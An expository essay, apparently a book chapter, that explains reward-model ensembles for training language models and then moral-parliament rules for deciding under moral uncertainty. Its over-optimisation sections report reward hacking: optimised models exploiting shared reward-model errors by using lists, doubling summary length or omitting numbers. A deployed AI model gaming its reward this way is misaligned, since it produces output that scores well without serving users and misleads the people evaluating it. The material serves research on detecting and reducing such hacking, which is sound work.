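A company that trains a language model has to satisfy many people and cannot ask them about every answer, so it trains a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Because any single reward model makes errors, some developers train several and combine their scores.

### Training on comparisons

People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

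$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β = 1. An option that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model in KL divergence. If π₀ is the original model and λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

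$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Any error in r therefore appears in an exponent. When λ = 1, an answer that scores 1 point too high becomes 2.7 times as probable as it should be, relative to correctly scored answers. When λ = 0.25, the factor is 55. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the resulting loss of true reward grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ.

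Best-of-n sampling also selects for errors. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. On average, half of the winning answer's lead over the average score is error, and that lead grows with n. Real errors can be worse. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues found that as optimisation continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and use "reward hacking" to mean exploiting a reward's errors.

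### Three rules and four answers

The table shows invented scores from three reward models for four answers to one question. The last three columns combine the scores by taking their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a quarter of their variance. Subtracting the variance penalises disagreement between the models.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
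|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but brief | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Correct and complete | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Off topic | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Long list that misses the question | 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.3 | 8 | 8.3 |

All three rules select the long list. Each model's score for it is at least 6 points too high, and the scores barely differ, so the penalty for disagreement is negligible.

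Without the list, each rule picks a different answer. The mean picks the off-topic answer because of Model 1's error. The minimum avoids that mistake but picks the brief answer, because a single low score is enough to rule out the complete one. The penalised mean picks the complete answer.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

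$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the reward models and β now sets the degree of caution. It is the penalised worst case from the flood wall example, with rewards in place of losses, so a very large β gives the mean and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the table's penalty corresponds to β = 2.

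The penalised mean can go wrong when the scores are far from normally distributed. Doubling the penalty would give the off-topic answer a combined score of 2, below all three of its individual scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% with five models.

Taking the minimum has a further weakness. Comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores, so subtracting 5 from all of Model 1's scores would leave its predictions unchanged, but the minimum would then pick the off-topic answer over the other three. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

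### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. A much larger "gold" reward model, used in place of people, labelled the training comparisons and scored the final answers.

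With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, optimising the mean still led to over-optimisation, but optimising the minimum or the penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

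Averaging handles errors like random label flips well. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by separately fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. The pretraining runs differed in their starting values and sample of text. They then compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

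When summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles whose members came from different runs raised it to 90%. Using a more cautious rule than the mean to combine the scores made little difference. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences compared the summaries, so it may have shared some of the errors. A separate language model that had not seen those preferences detected more reward hacking.

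Some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. In a dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid.

### What disagreement leaves out

As with the three timeline methods, averaging does not reduce an error that all the reward models share, and the spread of their scores reflects only their separate errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate the expected size of that spread. With J models whose separate errors u are independent and equally large,

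$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their mean.

Suppose each model's error has variance 1 and half of that variance is shared. Averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, while averaging just two fully independent models would lower it to 0.5. Averaging a hundred models with the shared error lowers it only to 0.505. The expected disagreement among five models is 0.4, and it would stay at 0.4 even if the shared variance rose tenfold on some unusual kind of answer.

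A gap in the training data can produce this kind of error. In the Reddit comparisons, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Every model could learn that longer is better, but the data contained few summaries long enough to show where that stops being true. Reinforcement learning then produced much longer summaries, and all the models extrapolated in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data.

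Adding more models to an ensemble cannot remove an error they all share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the result of optimising its mean converges to the result of optimising the average reward that the training process produces. If that average is biased, the bias remains. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. For example, every score would be the same if long lists were 6 points better than people think and the models' shared error on them were 6 points smaller.

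An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary. But a single stronger judge also makes errors, and random noise in its verdicts looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this distortion by using two outside measures with independent errors, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separately built judge.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

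Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement among annotators as well as among models. The experiments involved agents in small grids and simulated walking robots, not language models. Five estimators predicted the long-run value μ of each action, and three simulated annotators rated its reward. The agent ranked actions by

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h},$$

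where σ_m is the standard deviation of the value estimates and σ_h that of the annotators' ratings.

Each grid had a goal worth 10 points and trap squares that gave 4 points but worked against the true objective. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, and the new agent visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. On the smallest grid, the standard agent made about 16 trap visits per episode. Discounting only for disagreement among the value estimators reduced this to 4, discounting only for annotator disagreement reduced it to 9, and discounting for both reduced it to about zero. An agent that calculated both uncertainties but didn't discount for them made 13.5 visits per episode.

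These results depend heavily on how Singha simulated the annotators. One annotator's ratings were five times as noisy at traps as elsewhere, so disagreement marked the squares the agent needed to avoid. The method also assumes that the reward's error is small wherever uncertainty is low. An error shared by all the annotators and estimators, as with the long list in the table, violates this assumption.

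Although the new agent avoided traps, it did the task poorly on the largest grid, where it averaged 1.23 points and walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns on the smallest grid, but the two returns it gives, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. Singha acknowledges that real annotators have biases and changing preferences that the simulation leaves out, and that training takes two to three times as much computation.

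### What makes reward models err differently

Combining reward models from different pretraining runs helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but choosing models from different companies may add less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, and its preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this. Reward models usually start from language models, so they may inherit the same tendency.

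Overlap in preference data is another likely source of shared errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models' scores correlate with how closely an answer resembles the style of particular language models. Several widely used preference datasets contain many answers from the same model families, so reward models trained on them may learn to reward those families' styles.

Even random noise in the labels can push models towards the same shortcut. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of comparisons. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about people's preferences, yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The members of an ensemble trained on poor labels could therefore agree in favouring longer answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

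### Fitting weights to fresh judgements

Unlike the dates of future AI systems, answers from a language model are available to judge now. A developer can ask people to compare new answers and fit weights for the reward models to their choices. If people preferred answer yᵢ⁺ to yᵢ⁻ for question xᵢ, the developer can choose non-negative weights that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\big[r_k(x_i,y_i^+)-r_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

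Fitting the weights to preference comparisons resembles stacking, except that it blends scores instead of probabilities, so the weights need not sum to one. The reward models must not have trained on these comparisons, and the answers compared should come from the language model as currently optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 largest reward models for summarisation had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons, about 71%, so those comparisons gave little basis for preferring one model over another. The models disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation produced.

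In the table, comparisons between the complete answer and the off-topic one would move weight from Model 1 to Model 2, which ranks them correctly. But if people preferred the brief answer to the long list, no positive weights could reproduce that preference, because all three models score the list at least 3 points higher. If the weights were fitted only to such comparisons, they would all be zero. The developer would need to add something to the blend, such as a penalty for length, or retrain the reward models on the new comparisons.

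Research on learned weights has mostly used language models as judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to combine scores from several judges, each with its own scoring guide. The target labels came from simulated personas, so the study does not establish how well such weights reproduce real people's preferences. *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that fine-tuning on all the data did better than reweighting for three of four judges, possibly because one set of weights cannot represent trade-offs that change with context. Hierarchical stacking might help with such trade-offs.

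Better training data may help more than better weighting of the models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a single reward model trained on data that people helped select averaged 88.6 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 86.0 for an ensemble of language-model judges. The ensemble scored higher on two benchmarks, including one that tests correctness, and lower on most of the others, many of which involved subjective preferences. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the training comparisons instead of the finished models.

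### Moving away from the judged cases

Fitted weights are reliable only for answers like the ones people judged, and optimisation is designed to produce different ones. If people judged two typical answers to each question, they would almost never have seen one like the best of 12,500. Choosing the best of 12,500 moves the output up to 8.4 nats from the original model in KL divergence, compared with 1.8 nats for the best of 16. A stronger KL penalty, or choosing from fewer answers, keeps the output closer to the judged cases but also gives up some real improvement.

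The alternative is to collect new judgements as the language model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 questions, a large gold model compared its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the other approaches, which included averaging the reward models from successive rounds or taking their minimum. This is probably because each earlier model was trained only on answers from its own round but still helped score the answers in all later rounds. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round. For most methods the gains became smaller after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained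 after the fourth under every design.

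## Moral parliaments when no theory on the list is true

A developer who doubts a set of reward models can ask people to judge more answers, but a person who doubts every moral theory has no such judge and still has to act. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know all the relevant facts and still not know whether she has a duty to donate.

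Philosophers have proposed several rules for such decisions. Each rule starts from a list of moral theories and a credence, or degree of belief, in each theory. The credences usually sum to one, so in practice these rules share BMA's assumption that one of the listed theories is true.

### Following one theory or averaging them all

Suppose a person is choosing between options A, B and C and has some credence in each of three theories. The table shows each option's choiceworthiness under each theory, meaning how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that theory were true.

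| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The simplest rule is to follow one's favourite theory, the one with the highest credence. Here that is theory 1, so the person chooses A, even though A is worthless under the other two theories and B is nearly as good as A under theory 1.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of an option's values across the theories, weighted by the person's credence in each theory. B scores (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 6) = 7.3, while A and C each score 5, so the person chooses B.

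This average makes sense only if a unit means the same under every theory, which is often hard to establish. Suppose ordinary morality treats killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, and a rival theory treats the two as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues point out that under the rival theory, letting die could be as bad as killing is under ordinary morality, or killing could be only as bad as letting die is under ordinary morality. The first reading gives the rival theory 1,000 times as much influence on the average as the second. When theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling each one so that its values have the same variance. In the example, B still ranks first if we equalise the variance across the three options.

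### Delegates who bargain

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an idea he had developed with Toby Ord, in which a person unsure which moral theory is true imagines a parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might live mostly for themselves but donate some of their income to the cause that matters most to the utilitarian delegates.

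*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In the example, if nobody bargains, theory 1's delegates vote for A and the others vote for C. The result is an even lottery between A and C, worth 5 on average under every theory. B is worth 8, 7 and 6, so all the delegates gain by agreeing to vote for it.

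Under ordinary majority voting, a group with more than half the votes would have no reason to bargain. The lottery gives even small groups something to trade, but it could also select an option that almost everyone opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if the lottery were real, and then choose the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary and can be assumed not to.

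Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses, including some that are worse than the average of the two extremes. Their voting rule does not seem to produce these compromises. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and each gives 10 to its favourite option and 0 to the other's. A lottery between the two favourites is worth 5 to each side, so neither side's delegates would accept a compromise worth 4 to each unless they disliked risk.

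Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a standard formula for the outcome of bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. If option a is worth uᵢ(a) under theory i, the credence in that theory is pᵢ, and dᵢ is what the theory gets if the talks fail, the solution is

$$\max_a\;\prod_i\big(u_i(a)-d_i\big)^{p_i},$$

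where a can also be a lottery between options. Every theory must do at least as well as it would without an agreement. If failure means the even lottery between A and C, B gives the theories gains of 3, 2 and 1, and no other option or lottery has a higher product. B also wins if failure means the worst available outcome for each theory. Bargaining needs no common scale, because multiplying all of one theory's values by ten leaves the solution unchanged.

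The result can depend on how many decisions the delegates bargain over at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed budget either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
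|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the delegates take the two decisions separately, Nash bargaining recommends a coin toss for each, which is worth 0 on average under each theory. If they bargain over both together, each side concedes the issue it cares less about, and they reach the combination worth 9 under each theory. Bargaining over a whole lifetime of decisions would avoid such losses, but nobody could work out the result.

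Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that expected choiceworthiness was the better approach. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they say that which approach is better is an open question.

### Adding a theory nobody listed

Suppose the list of three theories leaves out a fourth, under which B is worth −50 and the other options are worth 0. Perhaps B destroys something whose value nobody has yet recognised. As long as the fourth theory is missing, averaging, voting and bargaining all lead to B.

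Now the person hears of the fourth theory and gives it a credence of 0.15. The other credences shrink in proportion, to 0.425, 0.255 and 0.17. B's expected choiceworthiness drops to (0.85 × 7.3) − (0.15 × 50) = −1.3, and A and C tie at 4.25. Any credence above 4.4% would have ruled out B.

Proportional voting still leads to B. The delegates of the first three theories hold 85% of the votes. If they all vote for B and the fourth theory's delegates split their votes evenly between A and C, the imagined lottery is worth 7.55, 6.7 and 5.85 to the first three theories. Without a deal, it would be worth 5 to each.

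The fourth theory's delegates can offer their votes to anyone who abandons B, since they do not mind whether A or C wins. Theory 1's delegates refuse, because those votes would raise A's chance to only 57.5%, which is worth 5.75 under theory 1, and they expect at least 6.8 from the deal on B. The fourth theory's delegates could win over theory 2's delegates or theory 3's, but not both, because theory 2's delegates would do better by returning to B. B therefore keeps at least 59.5% of the votes and wins.

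Nash bargaining gives a different answer because it requires everyone's consent. If failure to agree leads to an even lottery between A and C, the fourth theory's delegates get their best possible outcome without an agreement. They reject any agreement that gives B some probability, and no other mix of A and C is better for all the other delegates. The person therefore ends up with the lottery, which is worse than B under each of the first three theories. The same would happen if the person's credence in the fourth theory were 1%.

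| Rule | Three theories | With the fourth theory at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | A | A |
| Expected choiceworthiness | B | A or C |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal variances | B | B |
| Proportional chances voting | B | B |
| Nash bargaining, failure means the lottery | B | Even lottery between A and C |
| Nash bargaining, failure means each theory's worst outcome | B | Lottery: 52% B, 28% C, 20% A |

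Philosophers call a rule fanatical if it lets a theory with very low credence determine decisions because the theory assigns enormous stakes. For example, a theory on which any insect's death is as bad as a human's could dominate expected choiceworthiness even for someone who thought the theory almost certainly false. Newberry and Ord consider it an advantage of a parliament that a theory cannot gain seats by assigning higher stakes. But B therefore wins the vote whether the fourth theory values it at −50 or −50 million, even if that theory is correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find Nash bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism but not immune, and the veto in the table is a case where a theory with little credence determines the outcome.

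The parliament resists fanaticism, but its choices can form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. When the parliament considers two options at a time, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two thirds of the votes. Newberry and Ord call such cycles a major theoretical defect, and say that some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable for any rule that avoids fanaticism.

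### Dividing a theory into variants

There is no natural way to count moral theories, so it matters whether a rule's answer changes when someone divides a theory into several versions. Suppose the person realises that theory 1 comes in two versions that agree about this decision, and gives each a credence of 0.25. Theory 2 is now the favourite, with a credence of 0.3, so the favourite-theory rule switches from A to C.

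Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two theories as one only if a person is certain they will never give different advice in any situation that person faces. MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost every theory then splits into many versions. They imagine Tracy, who is nearly certain that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but unsure how much more. Her credence is divided among so many versions of this view that utilitarianism, in which she has little credence, becomes her favourite theory. Gustafsson has since argued against the rule in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022).

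The other rules in the table give the same answer after the split, provided the person divides theory 1's credence between the two versions. Expected choiceworthiness adds the versions' contributions, the versions' delegates can vote together, and the exponents in the Nash formula add. Someone who instead gives equal credence to every theory on the list favours whichever tradition has published the most variants, just as a second copy of N(4,1) drew weight away from the other candidates.

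### Dividing the money

A person deciding how to spend a budget can give each moral theory a share of it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that someone with 60% credence in one theory should spend 60% of their money as that theory recommends. They note that the funders of Open Philanthropy, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to follow a similar principle.

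Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely leads to such a split. Suppose a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens under a theory with 60% credence, and a fifth as much under a theory with 40%. The pills do more good per dollar on average, so all the money goes to them unless further donations become less effective.

Nash bargaining can recommend a split, but the shares may depend on attitudes to risk. In a report for the Happier Lives Institute, Lloyd gives the example of a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If failure to agree means a lottery for the whole budget, and the health theory is risk-averse, its delegate may accept 50% of the budget instead of 60% to avoid getting nothing.

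Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this by giving each theory's representative a proportional share of the money at the start. The representatives then trade only if both sides gain. For example, a utilitarian who wants more happy people to exist might fund fertility treatment, while an anti-natalist, who thinks it wrong to create people, might fund contraception. Their spending would cancel out, and both would rather fund bed nets, so they agree to spend the entire budget on those.

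If the options are indivisible, each representative gets a lottery ticket instead of money. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives a 10% chance that the person should push him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take the action the lottery is most likely to select, which here is not pushing.

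This version of bargaining also removes the fourth representative's veto in the earlier example, provided the other three can make a deal among themselves. They would agree to choose B if any of them won the lottery, giving B an 85% chance.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a form of the Nash formula that leaves out the credences as exponents, so its result depends on how people divide theories. In their example, an agreement that gains 4 units for each of two theories beats one that gains 2 for the first and 6 for the second, because 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12. If we divide the second theory into two identical versions, the products become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and 2 × 6 × 6 = 72, and the other agreement wins. Restoring the exponents would fix this.

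Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets donors compare these rules. Users give seats to worldviews, choose charitable projects and pick a rule for allocating the money. The researchers tried a parliament based on a survey of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good. Following the favourite theory sent the money to projects that reduce the risk of global catastrophe. Expected choiceworthiness divided it between shrimp welfare and AI projects, while Nash bargaining spread it widely. Increasing the assumed benefits of one project tenfold also changed several results, so factual errors can matter as much as the choice of rule.

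All the tool's worldviews weight the same kinds of consideration: who benefits, when they live, what sort of good they receive and how much risk is acceptable. Users can change the weights, but no setting can represent a theory in which something else matters. The wheelchair had the same limitation, since no weighting of speed and comfort could represent the vase.

### Why stacking has nothing to fit

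Stacking cannot set the credences, because no observation shows whether a moral theory values the options correctly. Alice can count the children the bed nets protected, but she cannot observe whether she had a duty to buy them.

A person could use their own moral judgements as data instead, and choose the weights that best predict their reactions to new cases. This would produce a good model of that person's opinions, but it would penalise a theory for disagreeing with them even when the opinions are wrong. For example, a theory that condemned slavery would have scored badly on the judgements of most slaveholders.

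Arguments can still give someone good reason to change a credence. But nobody can record how often such changes brought people closer to the moral truth, so nobody can calibrate the weights. MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave open what credences people should have, and list the question as one that needs more research.

### Who could speak for an unknown theory

One response is to reserve seats for theories nobody has thought of. This is a moral version of the catch-all hypothesis, and it has the same difficulty, because a delegate for "something else" has no basis for deciding how to vote. If such delegates abstain, the result is the same as if they had no seats. If they oppose any option that some possible theory condemns, they oppose everything, including doing nothing.

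Under expected choiceworthiness, the person has to guess how unlisted theories value each option on average. If 15% of the credence is reserved for those theories, B remains the best choice unless they value it at least 13 units below A and C. A theory that values B at −50 would reverse the decision, while one that values it at +50 would strengthen the case for B. The person has heard of neither theory, so assuming that such possibilities cancel out is also a guess.

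A delegate could do better by representing a suspicion instead of a complete theory. MacAskill and colleagues allow the entries on a list to be single moral considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Someone who thinks people have often wrongly ignored the suffering of outsiders could give seats to the claim that some group affected by B matters more than any listed theory implies. That claim can be true even if every complete theory on the list is false. But it covers only the kinds of mistake people already suspect, and its delegates still need a number of seats and an estimate of how bad B would be.

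If the decision concerns money, a donor could hold 15% of the budget in reserve until someone proposes a better theory. This leaves some resources for the unknown theory without requiring a guess about what it implies, but spending the other 85% could still cause harm that counts as harm only under that theory.

With imprecise credences, a person doesn't have to pick a single number. MacAskill and colleagues expect their account to work with imprecise credences too. Suppose the credence in the fourth theory could be anything from 0 to 0.15. B's expected choiceworthiness then ranges from −1.3 to 7.3, and A's and C's from 4.25 to 5. Judging each option by its lowest value rules out B, whereas maximality permits all three. The range for B assumes that the fourth theory gives it a value of −50, so it represents doubt about a theory the person can describe. For theories nobody has described, the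 values would need a range too, and almost any option could then be permissible.

### Keeping options open while learning

A person who expects to learn more about morality has a reason to avoid choices they cannot reverse. In the example with four theories, finding out whether the fourth is true would let the person choose B if it is false and A or C if it is true. The expected value would rise from 4.25 to 6.2, so the person should accept a delay that reduces the expected value by up to about 2 units if it would settle the question.

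MacAskill and colleagues make a similar calculation for a foundation with $10 million to spend. Its leader can buy a year of healthy human life for $100 through a malaria charity, or fund a campaign to free hens from cages. She gives 1% credence to a view on which the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the malaria charity. The malaria charity is her best choice, but learning for certain which view is correct would be worth $3.7 million to her. If the weight of philosophical argument were right 90% of the time, studying it would be worth $2.3 million. If it were right 75% of the time, studying it would be worth about $300,000. At 70%, studying it would be worth nothing, because no result would change her decision.

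The value of study therefore depends heavily on how reliable moral argument is, which nobody can measure. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often research has changed one's mind, though they acknowledge that people may give new arguments too much weight. The calculation also requires a list of possible discoveries, and nobody can estimate the value of finding a theory they have not imagined. But if B is irreversible, finding such a theory after B would be too late.

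Learning also complicates Kaczmarek and colleagues' solution to Jenny's problem. They have the delegates bargain over any plan that a person can decide on now. A longer plan leaves more room for trades, but only between theories already in the parliament. If Jenny commits herself to a ten-year plan and hears of a better theory in the second year, that theory's delegates arrive after the others have made their deals. Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should repeal its earlier decisions.

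Delay also does harm. Children die of malaria while a foundation studies ethics, and under an unlisted theory, the delay might be worse than any of the options.

### If no moral theory is true

A moral parliament may suit people who think that no moral theory is true. Someone could consider every argument, conclude that there is no moral fact left to discover, and still feel torn between helping people and protecting animals. This person would find it hard to justify maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which treats the decision as a gamble on which theory is correct. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that people facing moral uncertainty should seek a good compromise more than a good gamble, and a compromise can make sense even if no side is right.

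On this reading, leaving a theory off the list is not a factual mistake. If a person has no sympathy for the fourth theory, even on reflection, no hidden truth could make its verdict on B correct. They might still come to care about whatever B destroys and regret choosing B, so they have some reason to leave room for values they may hold later.

We also have to reinterpret the number of seats a theory gets, since it can no longer stand for the probability that the theory is true. The natural replacement is strength of commitment to the theory, but people may not be able to say whether they are 15% or 30% committed. MacAskill and colleagues argue that non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of beliefs, has great difficulty explaining moral uncertainty.

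The numbers are easier to interpret when a group is deciding, because seats can represent the group's members. Rethink Priorities also intends its tool for organisations whose members disagree, and those members can use it without agreeing that any moral theory is true. Such a parliament represents only its members, so the interests of hens or future people count only if some member cares about them.
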